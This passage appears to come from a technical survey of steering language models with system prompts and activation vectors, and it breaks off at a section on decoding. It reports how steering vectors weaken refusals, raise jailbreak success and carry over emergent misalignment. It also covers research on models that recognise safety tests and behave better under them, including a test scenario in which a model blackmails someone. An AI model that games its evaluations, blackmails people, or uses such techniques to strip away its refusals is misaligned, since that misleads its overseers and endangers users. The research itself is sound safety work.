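Even a careful, authorized prompt edit can make a model worse at something else. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the prompt for Claude Code, its coding agent, to make Claude Opus 4.7 write less. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) says that several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality.

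Users complained that Claude Code had got worse. The complaints were hard to interpret because two other changes, neither to the prompt, were also causing problems that spring. Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time, ran a broader set of tests, and found that one line was linked to a 3% drop on one test for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. It deleted that line on 20 April. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt, and it releases changes gradually if they might reduce the model's ability. This is stronger evidence than the other companies published, because Anthropic measured the effect of the prompt change.

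Instructions can also become outdated as models change. Keverenge (December 2026) reported in *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* that ChatGPT had stopped using some people's names unless they asked it to. OpenAI admitted that it had overcorrected when it instructed an earlier model to use names less often. Breunig (2026) writes in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* that prompts have to accommodate models and products that keep changing.

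### When outsiders can't see the prompt

The US government's chatbot at America.gov, launched on 29 September 2026, shows how little outsiders can learn from behaviour alone. At first it contradicted President Trump's claims when asked about the 2020 election. Weissert and colleagues (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* that the chatbot began replying that it couldn't answer "political questions" while Trump was still speaking at the launch. Legum (2026) found in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* that the chatbot refused a question about grocery prices in the afternoon but was answering such questions again by the evening.

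The next morning, the chatbot refused some users and answered others. It also refused to answer a question about election fraud but still contradicted Trump on inflation, according to New Vision's *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

A new system prompt could explain the refusals and would fit their timing, but *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) gives several other possibilities. The service uses both Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, which may treat the same question differently. It can also reuse stored answers for up to two hours. And if a question is on the borderline of what a model treats as political, the model may answer it one time and refuse it the next by chance. The government hasn't published the instructions, so nobody outside can tell which explanation is right.

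A public record of prompt changes at least lets outsiders check whether the prompt changed when the behaviour did. Anthropic keeps one for its Claude chat apps (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*). It shows, for instance, that Anthropic revised the Haiku 4.5 prompt on 18 January 2026, three months after the original. The record doesn't cover Claude Code, where the word limits caused problems.

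## How do steering vectors work, and how often do they have the intended effect?

Steering changes a model's activations directly, so it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction, whereas a model may misapply or ignore a system prompt. Most published experiments use open-weight models, whose activations any researcher can change.

### Building a steering vector

*From Weights to Activations* (2026) divides steering into three steps: choosing a concept, computing a vector that represents the concept's direction in the model's activations, and adding that vector at particular layers while the model generates text.

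The vector usually comes from contrasting examples. A developer who wants to reduce flattery could collect flattering and neutral answers to the same questions, run both sets through the model, and record the activations at one layer. The developer then averages the activations for each set and subtracts one average from the other. This cancels most of what the sets have in common, such as subject matter, and leaves the difference between flattering and neutral text. An early method, Activation Addition, used a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs, which gives more robust vectors.

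Suppose each activation had only two coordinates, and the activations averaged (3, 1) for flattering answers and (1, 1) for neutral ones. The steering vector would be v = (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0). To make the model less flattering, the developer subtracts v at that layer for every token, so an activation of (2.5, 4) becomes (0.5, 4). The second coordinate, which might represent the topic, doesn't change. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, and a trait's direction rarely lines up with one of them, but the arithmetic is the same.

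The developer still has to choose a layer and a strength (the number that multiplies v), usually by trial and error. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) tested all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B. Steering worked best around layer 26 for honesty and around layer 29 for compassion. Beyond layer 30, adding a large constant vector for compassion made the text much less coherent.

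Even at the right layer, stronger steering can make a model less able to write a valid answer. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates this ability from the model's preference for the intended trait. In a restaurant review, for example, preference is the choice between praise and complaint, and validity is whether the output is a readable review. Preference at first rose in proportion to the steering strength, then levelled off. Validity was highest near zero strength and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction. Xu and colleagues suggest that the later layers can only process activations similar to those that occurred in training, and that strong steering moves activations outside that range. Changing the weights instead produced similar curves, so the trade-off isn't unique to steering.

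### A constant vector is a change of bias

Many steps inside a model multiply an incoming vector h by a matrix of weights W and then add a fixed vector b, known as the bias. Adding a steering vector v with strength m gives

Wh + b + mv = Wh + (b + mv)

Xu and colleagues point out that adding a steering vector is the same computation as changing a bias. A model steered by a constant vector at every token therefore behaves exactly as it would if a few thousand of its parameters had been changed, even though its stored weights haven't.

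Adding a steering vector is equivalent to adding a bias only if the system steers every token, because a bias applies to all of them. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) adds that a constant offset can't be absorbed into the weight matrices. Models in the Llama family have no bias where the vector is added, so a developer who wanted to make the change permanent would have to add one.

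Another kind of steering removes an activation's entire component along the trait's direction, rather than subtracting a fixed amount. In the example, this would turn (2.5, 4) into (0, 4). If d is a vector of length one in that direction, the method replaces an activation h with h − d(d·h). Because this operation is linear, the developer can apply it once to every matrix that contributes to the activations and get the same result without extra computation when the model runs.

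If steering is applied by editing the weights, the system no longer uses the original frozen weights, and later training can reverse the effect. Glass and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusing harmful requests from five models, which cut their average refusal rate from 90% to 6%. After ordinary fine-tuning on a dataset in which about 0.1% of the examples were refusals, the rate rose to 61%. Yet the fine-tuning undid less than 1% of the edit to the weights. The models were now refusing through a different mechanism, so checking that an edit is still in place doesn't show that it still works.

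### Steering only when needed

Constant steering changes even activations that were already fine. In the flattery example, an activation of (1.5, 4) is closer to the neutral average than to the flattering one, but subtracting v moves it to (−0.5, 4), well past neutral. Activation capping instead changes only activations that exceed a limit. If the limit on the first coordinate is 2, (2.5, 4) moves only to (2, 4), and (1.5, 4) doesn't change.

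For a desirable trait, the limit is a minimum, τ, on the activation's projection onto v. This projection is h·v, where h is the activation and v now has length one, and it measures how far the activation lies along v. If the projection is below τ, the system adds just enough of v to raise it to τ.

Herbster and colleagues developed two related methods that change an activation only if its projection falls on the wrong side of a boundary between good and bad examples. Steer-to-Target-Projection moves the projection to a fixed target among the good examples. Steer-to-Mirror-Projection reflects it across the boundary, so tokens further from the boundary move more. The table shows how each method changes three tokens, assuming a boundary (or floor) of 2 and a target of 3.

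| Method | Token at 0.5 | Token at 1.9 | Token at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant addition of 2 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Capping with a floor of 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Steer to target | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Steer to mirror | 3.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

Other conditional methods steer only when the input has certain properties. All of these methods require someone to set a boundary, and setting it in the wrong place brings back the drawback of constant steering.

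### Capping along the Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used capping to keep chat models in their usual role as a helpful assistant. They prompted three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 characters each, from editor to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers per character. A second model judged how fully each answer stayed in role. For each model, they took the average activation when it answered as itself and subtracted the average over the characters it had fully played, which gave a direction they call the Assistant Axis. Consultants and analysts lie near one end, and ghosts and hermits near the other.

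The axis matters for safety because a common kind of jailbreak tells the model to play a character who would comply with a harmful request. Such prompts produced harmful responses 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with at most 4.5% for the same requests without the role-play.

Lu and colleagues set the floor at the 25th percentile of the projections they had recorded, roughly where the average default answer lies. Capping a single layer had little effect, so they capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On 1,100 jailbreak attempts, harmful responses fell by nearly 60%, or by roughly 50% according to Anthropic's own summary of the work. Performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same.

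The effect is large and the side effects are small, but this is far from a guarantee. If jailbreaks succeed 65% to 89% of the time, a 60% reduction still lets about a quarter to a third of attempts succeed. Lu and colleagues also compared many combinations of layers and floors and reported the best, so the reduction might be smaller on new prompts. They give capping results for Qwen and Llama only, and none of the three models was a frontier model or used step-by-step reasoning.

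Models can also leave the assistant role when nobody is attacking them. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, requests for help with code or writing kept the models near the assistant end of the axis, while therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness moved them away. In one conversation, Llama's replies ended up encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. When Lu and colleagues replayed the user's messages with capping, its replies acknowledged the distress and suggested contact with other people. A handful of cases like this can't show how often capping would help, but they illustrate a fault that develops gradually over a conversation, which single-question tests can easily miss.

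A floor that doesn't affect normal behaviour in English may affect it in other languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. The model's default state was above the English floor in English but below it in the other 30 languages. Capping at that floor would therefore alter ordinary answers in those languages, especially the ones with little text online. They compared activation positions but didn't test the quality of capped answers, so the size of the harm is unknown. The finding that capping preserves ability comes from English tests and shouldn't be assumed to hold in other languages, such as Swahili.

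### Steering towards honesty

Herbster and colleagues asked whether steering could keep a model honest when its system prompt tells it to lie. They wrote 50 scenarios in which the model has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. Each scenario had two system prompts, identical except for a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. The model answered under both prompts, and a logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) found the direction that best separated the honest answers from the dishonest ones. The two conditional methods also used the classifier's boundary.

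On 112 new scenarios with the dishonest prompt, all three methods substantially restored honesty in Llama-3.3-70B, with a judging model giving scores of about 62 to 77 out of 100. The methods differed more in how much they reduced general ability. Constant addition lowered scores on all three tests of general ability even at its best setting, and scores collapsed at higher strengths. Steer-to-mirror preserved ability best. Steer-to-target preserved it nearly as well, except when steering Llama for honesty. There, the activations for ordinary questions fell near or below the boundary, so the method treated them as dishonest and moved them all the way to the target, as it does with the token at 1.9 in the table.

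Steering also made the model repeat itself in long conversations. Over five turns of questions about a concealed failure, all three methods kept the model honest, but it repeated its own sentences most with constant addition and least with steer-to-mirror.

The honesty vector also worked in situations unlike the ones used to build it. On MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict the answers they would otherwise give, steer-to-target raised Llama's honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2%. In Among Us, a game in which impostors win by lying to their crewmates, steering the impostors raised the crewmates' win rate from 49% to 95%. Fine-tuning a copy of Llama on risky financial data made it broadly misaligned and lowered its MASK score to 46.2%, and the original model's vector raised that score to 79.4%. Developers may therefore be able to reuse a vector on later versions of a model, though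 they would need to test it on each one.

Other researchers have found steering weaker than prompting or fine-tuning. Herbster and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the quality of the contrasting examples and the choice of layer. That is plausible, and it means good results depend on careful work for each model and trait.

The choice of direction also matters. An automated investigator using the honesty vector uncovered, in 80% to 90% of cases, hidden behaviours that models had been trained not to admit. This was about twice the rate of an earlier steering tool. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) instead used a vector for the behaviour itself. It applied the vector to a model trained to switch into French and asked the model to describe its habits. At the best setting, the model gave a clean description on 8% of prompts, compared with 89%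 for a method that uses training. When the steering was too strong, the model started speaking French.

### Why some vectors fail

A steering vector that works on average can still push some answers the wrong way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied these cases in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each question, Braun measured how far steering moved the model's scores towards the intended answer. Questions where steering moved the scores away from that answer are "anti-steerable", and their share varied by behaviour.

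Two properties of the training examples predicted how well a vector would work. The first is how closely the differences between paired examples agree in direction. Suppose one pair differs by (5, 0) and another by (−1, 0). Their average is (2, 0), the same vector as in the flattery example, but it points the wrong way for the second pair. Braun measured agreement by the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the final vector. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Steering had larger effects on behaviours with higher average similarity, and fewer of their questions were anti-steerable.

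The other predictor is how well the vector separates the positive examples from the negative ones. Braun projected both groups onto the line through their averages and divided the distance between the averages by the typical spread within each group. Steering was less reliable where the groups overlapped heavily.

More example pairs probably won't improve a poor vector, since about 150 were enough to give a stable direction for most behaviours. Seven ways of prompting the model for examples gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one vector tended to be hard to steer with the others. Braun concludes that the model may represent some behaviours in a way that no single direction can capture.

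A developer can compute both measures with little effort before steering anything, so they can serve as an early warning. Braun's evidence comes from one small, older model choosing between two answers, so the measures don't give a failure rate for current systems. When steering is used for safety, the share of cases it makes worse deserves as much attention as its average effect.

### Steering during training instead

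In 2025 Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an automated process can extract one from only a plain-language description of the trait. At run time, a developer can subtract the vector to suppress the trait. In preventative steering, the developer instead adds the unwanted trait's vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the added vector already supplies the trait, training is less likely to build it into the weights.

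*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) compared the two approaches while teaching Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts about recent events. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93%, but the model also made things up more often. Subtracting the hallucination vector at run time returned hallucination to its original level but cut accuracy on the new facts to 37%. Preventative steering reduced hallucination by the same amount, with accuracy at 79%. Run-time subtraction likely lowers accuracy because stating a newly learned fact and making one up look similar inside the model, so suppressing one also suppresses the other.

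Preventative steering is less effective in other settings. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data full of sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the trait to 89–100%. At the highest strength they tried, preventative steering left it at 27.9–94.6%. Run-time steering reduced the traits to below 6%, but they applied it to the original models, which started at only 4–34%, so the two results aren't comparable. They also steered only one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi had steered all of them, which may explain some of the difference between the studies.

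For a model that is already trained, only the run-time version is available. It can suppress a trait strongly, but sometimes at a high price. In one of Tang and colleagues' tests, suppressing hallucination in Llama reduced the coherence of its answers to 40%. (Preventative steering also changed how often the models refused harmful requests.)

### Models that recover from steering

Steering doesn't depend on the model following an instruction, but a model can still partly counteract it. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models to explain simple tasks while steering them towards unrelated concepts. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a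 mostly relevant explanation, even though the steering was still active.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in this way in 7.4% of 4,877 steered trials, and the new attempt was better in 3.8% of the trials. Four smaller models restarted and improved their answers less than 1% of the time. No restarts occurred in 7,892 trials without steering. The figures count only explicit restarts, so they would exclude a model that returned to the subject without comment.

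Much of this self-correction may be a reaction to the text already in the answer. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered Llama the off-topic opening of an answer, it corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time. But the existing text doesn't explain everything, because steered answers stayed on topic after a correction better than the preceding relevant text alone would predict.

It isn't clear whether models would resist steering meant to make them safer, since these vectors were deliberately chosen to be irrelevant to the question. Prompts and steering can also work against each other, which is a more immediate concern for developers. Adding an instruction to get back on track after going off-topic raised the rate of successful corrections from 3.8% to 14.8%. An operator could add such a line to a system prompt for good reasons and weaken a steering vector that someone else had tested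 without it.

### Detection without resistance

Researchers also use steering in safety tests, for example to bring out behaviour that a model doesn't normally show. A model that could tell when someone was steering it might behave differently during the test. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (*Steering Awareness*, 2025) fine-tuned seven models to report whether a vector had been added to their activations and which concept it represented. On 121 concepts not in the training data, the best model detected 95.5% of the added vectors and named the right concept 71.2% of the time. None of the seven reported a vector when there was none. Before this training, no model detected more than 8.1% of the vectors.

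The models had learned to recognize vectors built by averaging and subtracting, and they also detected vectors from other methods that pointed in similar directions. But the model tested detected only 1% to 9% of vectors of the same size from methods that gave very different directions.

Detecting a vector didn't help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, and all five gave the wrong answer more often after the detection training, by 4.3 to 25.4 percentage points. This was partly because strong steering had often made the original models produce gibberish, which doesn't count as the intended wrong answer, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave it. Even without steering, the detection training raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen 2.5 32B complied with from 1% to 23%.

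## What else changes when a steering vector is applied?

A steering vector built to change one trait often changes others, including how readily the model refuses harmful requests. Much of the research on side effects concerns refusal, because a model that stops refusing is an immediate danger and because refusal is easy to test.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. They located it by averaging the activations for harmful requests and subtracting the average for harmless ones. The further an activation lies along this direction, the more likely the model is to refuse. A steering vector for another trait usually has a component along this direction, so adding the vector also makes refusal more or less likely.

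The size of this side effect depends on the cosine similarity between the two directions. If a developer adds a steering vector of length one at strength 4, and its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is −0.3, the refusal component of every steered activation changes by 4 × (−0.3) = −1.2.

Suppose, to simplify, that a model refuses whenever this component is above 1. An openly harmful request might produce a value of 3, which steering lowers to 1.8, so the model still refuses. The same request disguised by a jailbreak might produce only 1.5, which steering lowers to 0.3, so the model answers. A developer who tested the steered model only with openly harmful requests would miss this failure.

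In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in six open models with 3 to 32 billion weights. They built contrastive vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, none of them explicitly about refusal. They steered each model with these vectors while sending it harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard set of 100, both as written and with two simple jailbreaks.

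On plain requests, steering usually changed the share of harmful answers by less than 15 percentage points. With jailbreaks, some vectors raised it by more than 30 points. Across all the tests, the changes ranged from a 50-point decrease to a 57-point increase. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, gave harmful answers to 4% of plain requests without steering. Steering it towards self-awareness raised this to 42%, and adding a jailbreak as well raised it to 80%.

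The name of a trait was a poor guide to how steering towards it would change the model's other behaviour. Steering towards sycophancy generally made jailbreaks more successful, as one might expect of a more compliant model. But a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights made jailbreaks less successful and made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

The cosine with the refusal direction was a much better guide. In the five larger models, it explained at least 85% of the variation in how different vectors affected one of the jailbreaks, but in the smallest model it explained only 2%. To test whether the overlap was the cause, Li and colleagues removed each vector's component along the refusal direction and repeated the tests. In the five larger models, this reduced the average change in harmful answers by only about 15% to 25%. For Qwen2.5-14B under one jailbreak, the average change fell from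 20.6 points to 17.4.

The overlap is probably not the whole explanation, because removing it didn't eliminate most of the change. Refusal may depend on several directions, or later layers may convert the rest of the vector into a change along the refusal direction. A developer can therefore use the cosine as a quick warning sign, but can't make a vector safe just by removing the overlap.

### Random vectors and harmless concepts

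Steering with random vectors can make models comply with harmful requests, even though a random vector has almost no overlap with the refusal direction. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 coordinates, so the cosine between a random direction and any given one is typically about 0.016.

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) steered models from several families and gave them harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Without steering, the models complied with none of the requests. Steering in a random direction raised compliance to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. In the largest comparison, of 1,000 random directions, average compliance was 4.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8% for Qwen2.5-7B.

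The judging model had instructions to count incoherent text as safe, so these answers weren't gibberish. When people checked 100 answers it had marked as harmful, they agreed with 94 of its judgments. The steering was strong, with a vector three quarters as long as Llama's average activation, but Llama's score on a general knowledge test fell by less than 1%. A developer checking only for lost ability would have considered this strength acceptable.

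Korznikov and colleagues also tested directions that stand for recognizable concepts. They took these from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into features that each tend to respond to one concept. Average compliance was again 4.6%. Of 1,000 features, 817 made Llama comply with at least one harmful request. The most effective feature, which represents verbs expressing possibility, such as "might", made it comply with 35 of the 100.

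Steering with a feature that made the model comply with one category of harmful request was only slightly more likely than average to make it comply with another, so a short safety test can easily miss the requests that a particular vector affects. In a public steering service run by the interpretability company Goodfire, a feature labelled "brand identity" led Llama to write a disclaimer followed by the harmful content, even at the default settings.

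The 30 most harmful features had an average cosine similarity of 0.027 with the refusal direction, so overlap can't explain their effect. The two studies may still be compatible. Overlap could determine which contrastive vectors do the most damage, and a strong enough push in almost any direction could sometimes disrupt the computation that leads to refusal. Korznikov and colleagues favour this second kind of explanation, partly because steering did much less damage in the late layers than in the early and middle ones.

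An attacker who can choose the vector does far better than chance. A vector designed for an attack raised compliance to 50.4% on Llama-3.1-70B and 63.4% on Falcon3-7B. Most chatbot users can't steer the model, but a company that lets customers supply their own vectors takes on this risk.

### Side effects that ordinary safety tests miss

Safety-trained models sometimes refuse to answer harmless questions, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, and a steering vector can reduce these mistakes. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, examined how such vectors affect the refusals that developers want to keep.

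They tested five steering methods on four open models with up to 8 billion weights. The versions reported here were also designed to preserve refusal of harmful requests. One method, partial orthogonalization, finds the direction associated with mistaken refusals, subtracts its overlap with the direction for justified refusals, and removes what remains from the activations. The table shows results before and after steering with this method. Safety is scored out of 100, based on ratings from a model trained to detect harmful content.

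| Model | Harmless requests answered (%) | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 → 93 | 97 → 94 | 55 → 30 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84 → 91 | 88 → 93 | 60 → 48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68 → 96 | 95 → 96 | 92 → 83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63 → 72 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 50 |

Steering reduced safety under jailbreaks in all 20 combinations of model and method, by 5 to 30 points. On the first two measures, the steered models answered more harmless requests, were about as safe as before on harmful ones that didn't use a jailbreak, and mostly kept their general knowledge, mathematical ability and fluency.

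Goyal and Daumé looked at the activations to find out why, and found that harmful requests with a jailbreak attached produced activations close to those of harmless requests. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests therefore also makes it more willing to answer these harmful ones, much as in the example with the threshold of 1. Partial orthogonalization reduced safety less than plain averaging and subtracting did in every model, but it didn't solve the problem. This agrees with what Li and colleagues found when they removed the overlap.

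*Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that even vectors unrelated to refusal, learned from harmless examples, substantially increased the success of jailbreaks. One of these vectors was for writing answers in JSON format. The vectors had this effect partly because they made the model less likely to begin its answer with the words of a refusal. This result suggests that developers should repeat safety tests even when they add a vector that is only meant to change formatting.

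### Misalignment carried over from another model

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked whether a steering vector could produce it without changing the model's weights.

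In one experiment, six open models were each steered with a vector taken from a version of the same model fine-tuned on insecure code. Without steering, the original models gave answers that were both harmful and coherent to at most 2.9% of the requests in StrongREJECT, a set covering subjects from disinformation to illegal goods. With steering, the rate was between 11.2% and 57.5%, and for every model it was higher than the fine-tuned version's rate. For example, the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B had a rate of 0.6%, while the steered original had a rate of 20.5%.

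A company could decide not to release a badly fine-tuned model but still bring its behaviour into the original, safe model through a steering vector. Inspecting the weights would not reveal this, because the vector leaves them unchanged.

Cao and colleagues used StrongREJECT and a second test set, both made up of harmful requests, so their results mainly show that refusal broke down across many subjects. Betley and colleagues had also found harmful answers to open-ended questions that didn't ask for anything harmful, and they distinguished this from an ordinary jailbreak. Cao and colleagues' results are weaker evidence that steering makes a model behave badly without being asked to.

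The source of the vector mattered a great deal. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code didn't cause a comparable increase, so steering doesn't inevitably cause this damage. Fine-tuning the steered model can matter too. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B in which steering towards one behaviour also produced another. This didn't happen without the fine-tuning, though each condition used only ten questions. A vector that is safe on one version of a model may therefore have side effects on the next.

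### Steering models that recognize tests

Developers also steer models during safety tests. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Steering can suppress the recognition, but the steered model then differs from the one people will use. Its behaviour is evidence about the deployed model only if the vector removes the awareness and changes little else.

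Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a section on this method. *Tim Hua's Shortform* explains that the model had become more aware of evaluations during training. Anthropic steered it with sparse autoencoder features related to testing and with contrasting statements, such as claims that a scenario was real and claims that it was fiction. This reduced how often the model said it was being tested.

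Anthropic did the same for a later model, and *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes that model's system card. One vector moderately increased misaligned behaviour and made the model mention testing less often. The other vectors and the random controls had much smaller effects. This is some evidence that the first vector did more than disturb the model, though a random vector is a weak control.

Steering has worked where researchers knew in advance how the model should behave. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, researchers trained a model to add type hints (notes about what kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. A steering vector made it write code during evaluations as it would in deployment. But a coding habit has little to do with refusal, so the result doesn't rule out side effects on safety.

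Prompts may sometimes work better than steering vectors. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model that produces a certain marker more often when its prompt describes a scenario as an evaluation. Adding a line to the system prompt saying that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero, while steering vectors had less effect.

When steering does increase harmful behaviour, the cause can be hard to establish. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports mixed effects across models, but steering Qwen3 towards being unaware that it was being tested doubled the rate at which it carried out harmful tasks. The model may have been behaving well because it recognized the test, or the vector may have directly weakened its tendency to refuse, as random vectors did in Korznikov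 and colleagues' experiments.

A team at the UK AI Security Institute examined this problem in 2026 by repeating Anthropic's method on GLM-5, an open-weight Chinese model, in a scenario where an AI agent has an opportunity to blackmail someone. The team published its results on LessWrong. Smith's AI-generated news summary, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, describes them without giving exact rates.

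Alongside vectors for evaluation and deployment, the team tried control vectors built from pairs of sentences unrelated to either. The sentences in one pair differed only in whether a woman placed a book on the top or the bottom shelf. This vector affected blackmail about as much as a vector meant to suppress evaluation awareness. The model typically resorted to blackmail when steered towards the bottom shelf, but when steered towards the top shelf it often said it was being tested, and it never blackmailed anyone.

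If a steering vector for bookshelves can make a model blackmail someone, blackmail under an "evaluation awareness" vector is weak evidence that evaluation awareness had been preventing it. The team still thought Anthropic's experiments had probably revealed real gaming of evaluations.

### What a vector's label establishes

Random controls had little effect in Anthropic's tests, while the book vector had a large effect in the UK team's. The two teams used different models and different kinds of control. A random direction is nearly at right angles to any direction of interest, but the difference between the activations for two real sentences lies in a part of the activation space that the model uses, and it may partly overlap with the vector under test.

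In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured how much such overlap matters. They built a contrastive vector to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic and compared it with 960 other directions. A third of these were random, and another third were random combinations of the main directions in which the activations vary. For the rest, they randomly swapped the positive and negative examples in some of the original pairs before averaging. They scaled each vector to change the model's predictions on unrelated text by about the same amount, measured by KL divergence. The table groups the directions by their cosine with the original vector.

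| Average cosine with the original vector | Effect on sycophancy, as a share of the original vector's |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |
| 1.00 | 100% |

Vectors pointing the opposite way had the opposite effect, so the direction matters. But a vector with a cosine of only 0.30 produced nearly three quarters of the effect. The original vector beat all 320 purely random directions, which is the usual evidence that a vector is specific to its concept. However, four of the 320 directions built from swapped pairs beat it, and it failed the strict test Luo and colleagues had specified in advance. They caution that failing to establish specificity doesn't prove its absence. Vectors for switching from English to French passed a similar test in two models, so the standard can be met.

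These figures come from one behaviour and one layer of one model. If they hold more widely, a label such as "anti-sycophancy" identifies the examples used to build a vector, and many vectors with other labels could have much the same effect.

*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with features for sycophancy raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features for scheming. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, a post about Qwen3.6-27B, uses a vector that contrasts automated graders with human ones. A commenter asked whether the bad behaviour comes from moving towards the automated grader or away from the human one, and suggested that several grading vectors share a direction representing the presence of any grader.

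A steering vector's label can also misdescribe the behaviour it changes. A less sycophantic model should correct users who are mistaken and agree with those who are right. Luo and colleagues tested for both, using two models and two ways of scoring the possible answers. Steering improved the scores in all four cases when the user was wrong, but lowered them in three of the four when the user was right. This suggests that steering mainly made the models disagree. But when people rated the models' freely written answers, the vector for one model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, increased corrections of mistaken users without worsening answers to users who were right. Whether a vector seems to work can therefore depend on how researchers measure its effect.

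### Ways to limit the side effects

Steering can also make a model safer. Capping along the Assistant Axis did so, and some of Li and colleagues' vectors made jailbreaks less successful. Developers may be able to keep such benefits and avoid much of the damage if they choose the method and strength carefully.

The simplest precaution is to apply the vector at a lower strength, though this usually weakens the intended effect too. When Cao and colleagues varied the strength of an insecure-code vector on Qwen3.5-27B, the share of answers that were both harmful and coherent rose from 0.3% at strength 1 to 37.4% at strength 2.5. It was zero at strength 5, but only because the model was writing gibberish. Testing also has to include attacks. Goyal and Daumé chose strengths that best balanced answering harmless requests with refusing harmful ones, and the models still became less resistant to jailbreaks.

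Conditional methods preserve general ability better than constant steering, but this is weak evidence of safety. Goyal and Daumé's models mostly kept their general ability and still became easier to jailbreak. A condition based on activations may also fail to distinguish a disguised harmful request from a harmless one if the two produce similar activations. Capping has at least been tested directly against jailbreaks, but not against attackers who could adapt to the defence.

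Developers can get a clearer idea of what a vector does by comparing it with random vectors and unrelated contrastive ones, reversing its sign, and testing situations in which the intended trait and a cruder one would lead to different answers. *SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) offers a benchmark that measures steering's effects on secondary behaviours such as sycophancy, as well as its intended effects on bias, harmful output and hallucination. These controls make test results easier to interpret, but they don't make the steered model more resistant to attack.

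Developers could also include jailbreaks among the examples used to build or tune a vector. Goyal and Daumé consider this a natural remedy but warn that it may not protect against new attacks.

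## What can be enforced while the model chooses each token?

A decoding rule acts on the next-token probabilities after the model has computed them, so it can make any token impossible by setting its probability to exactly zero. Prompts and steering vectors can't do this because they change the probabilities indirectly.

### Forcing a valid format

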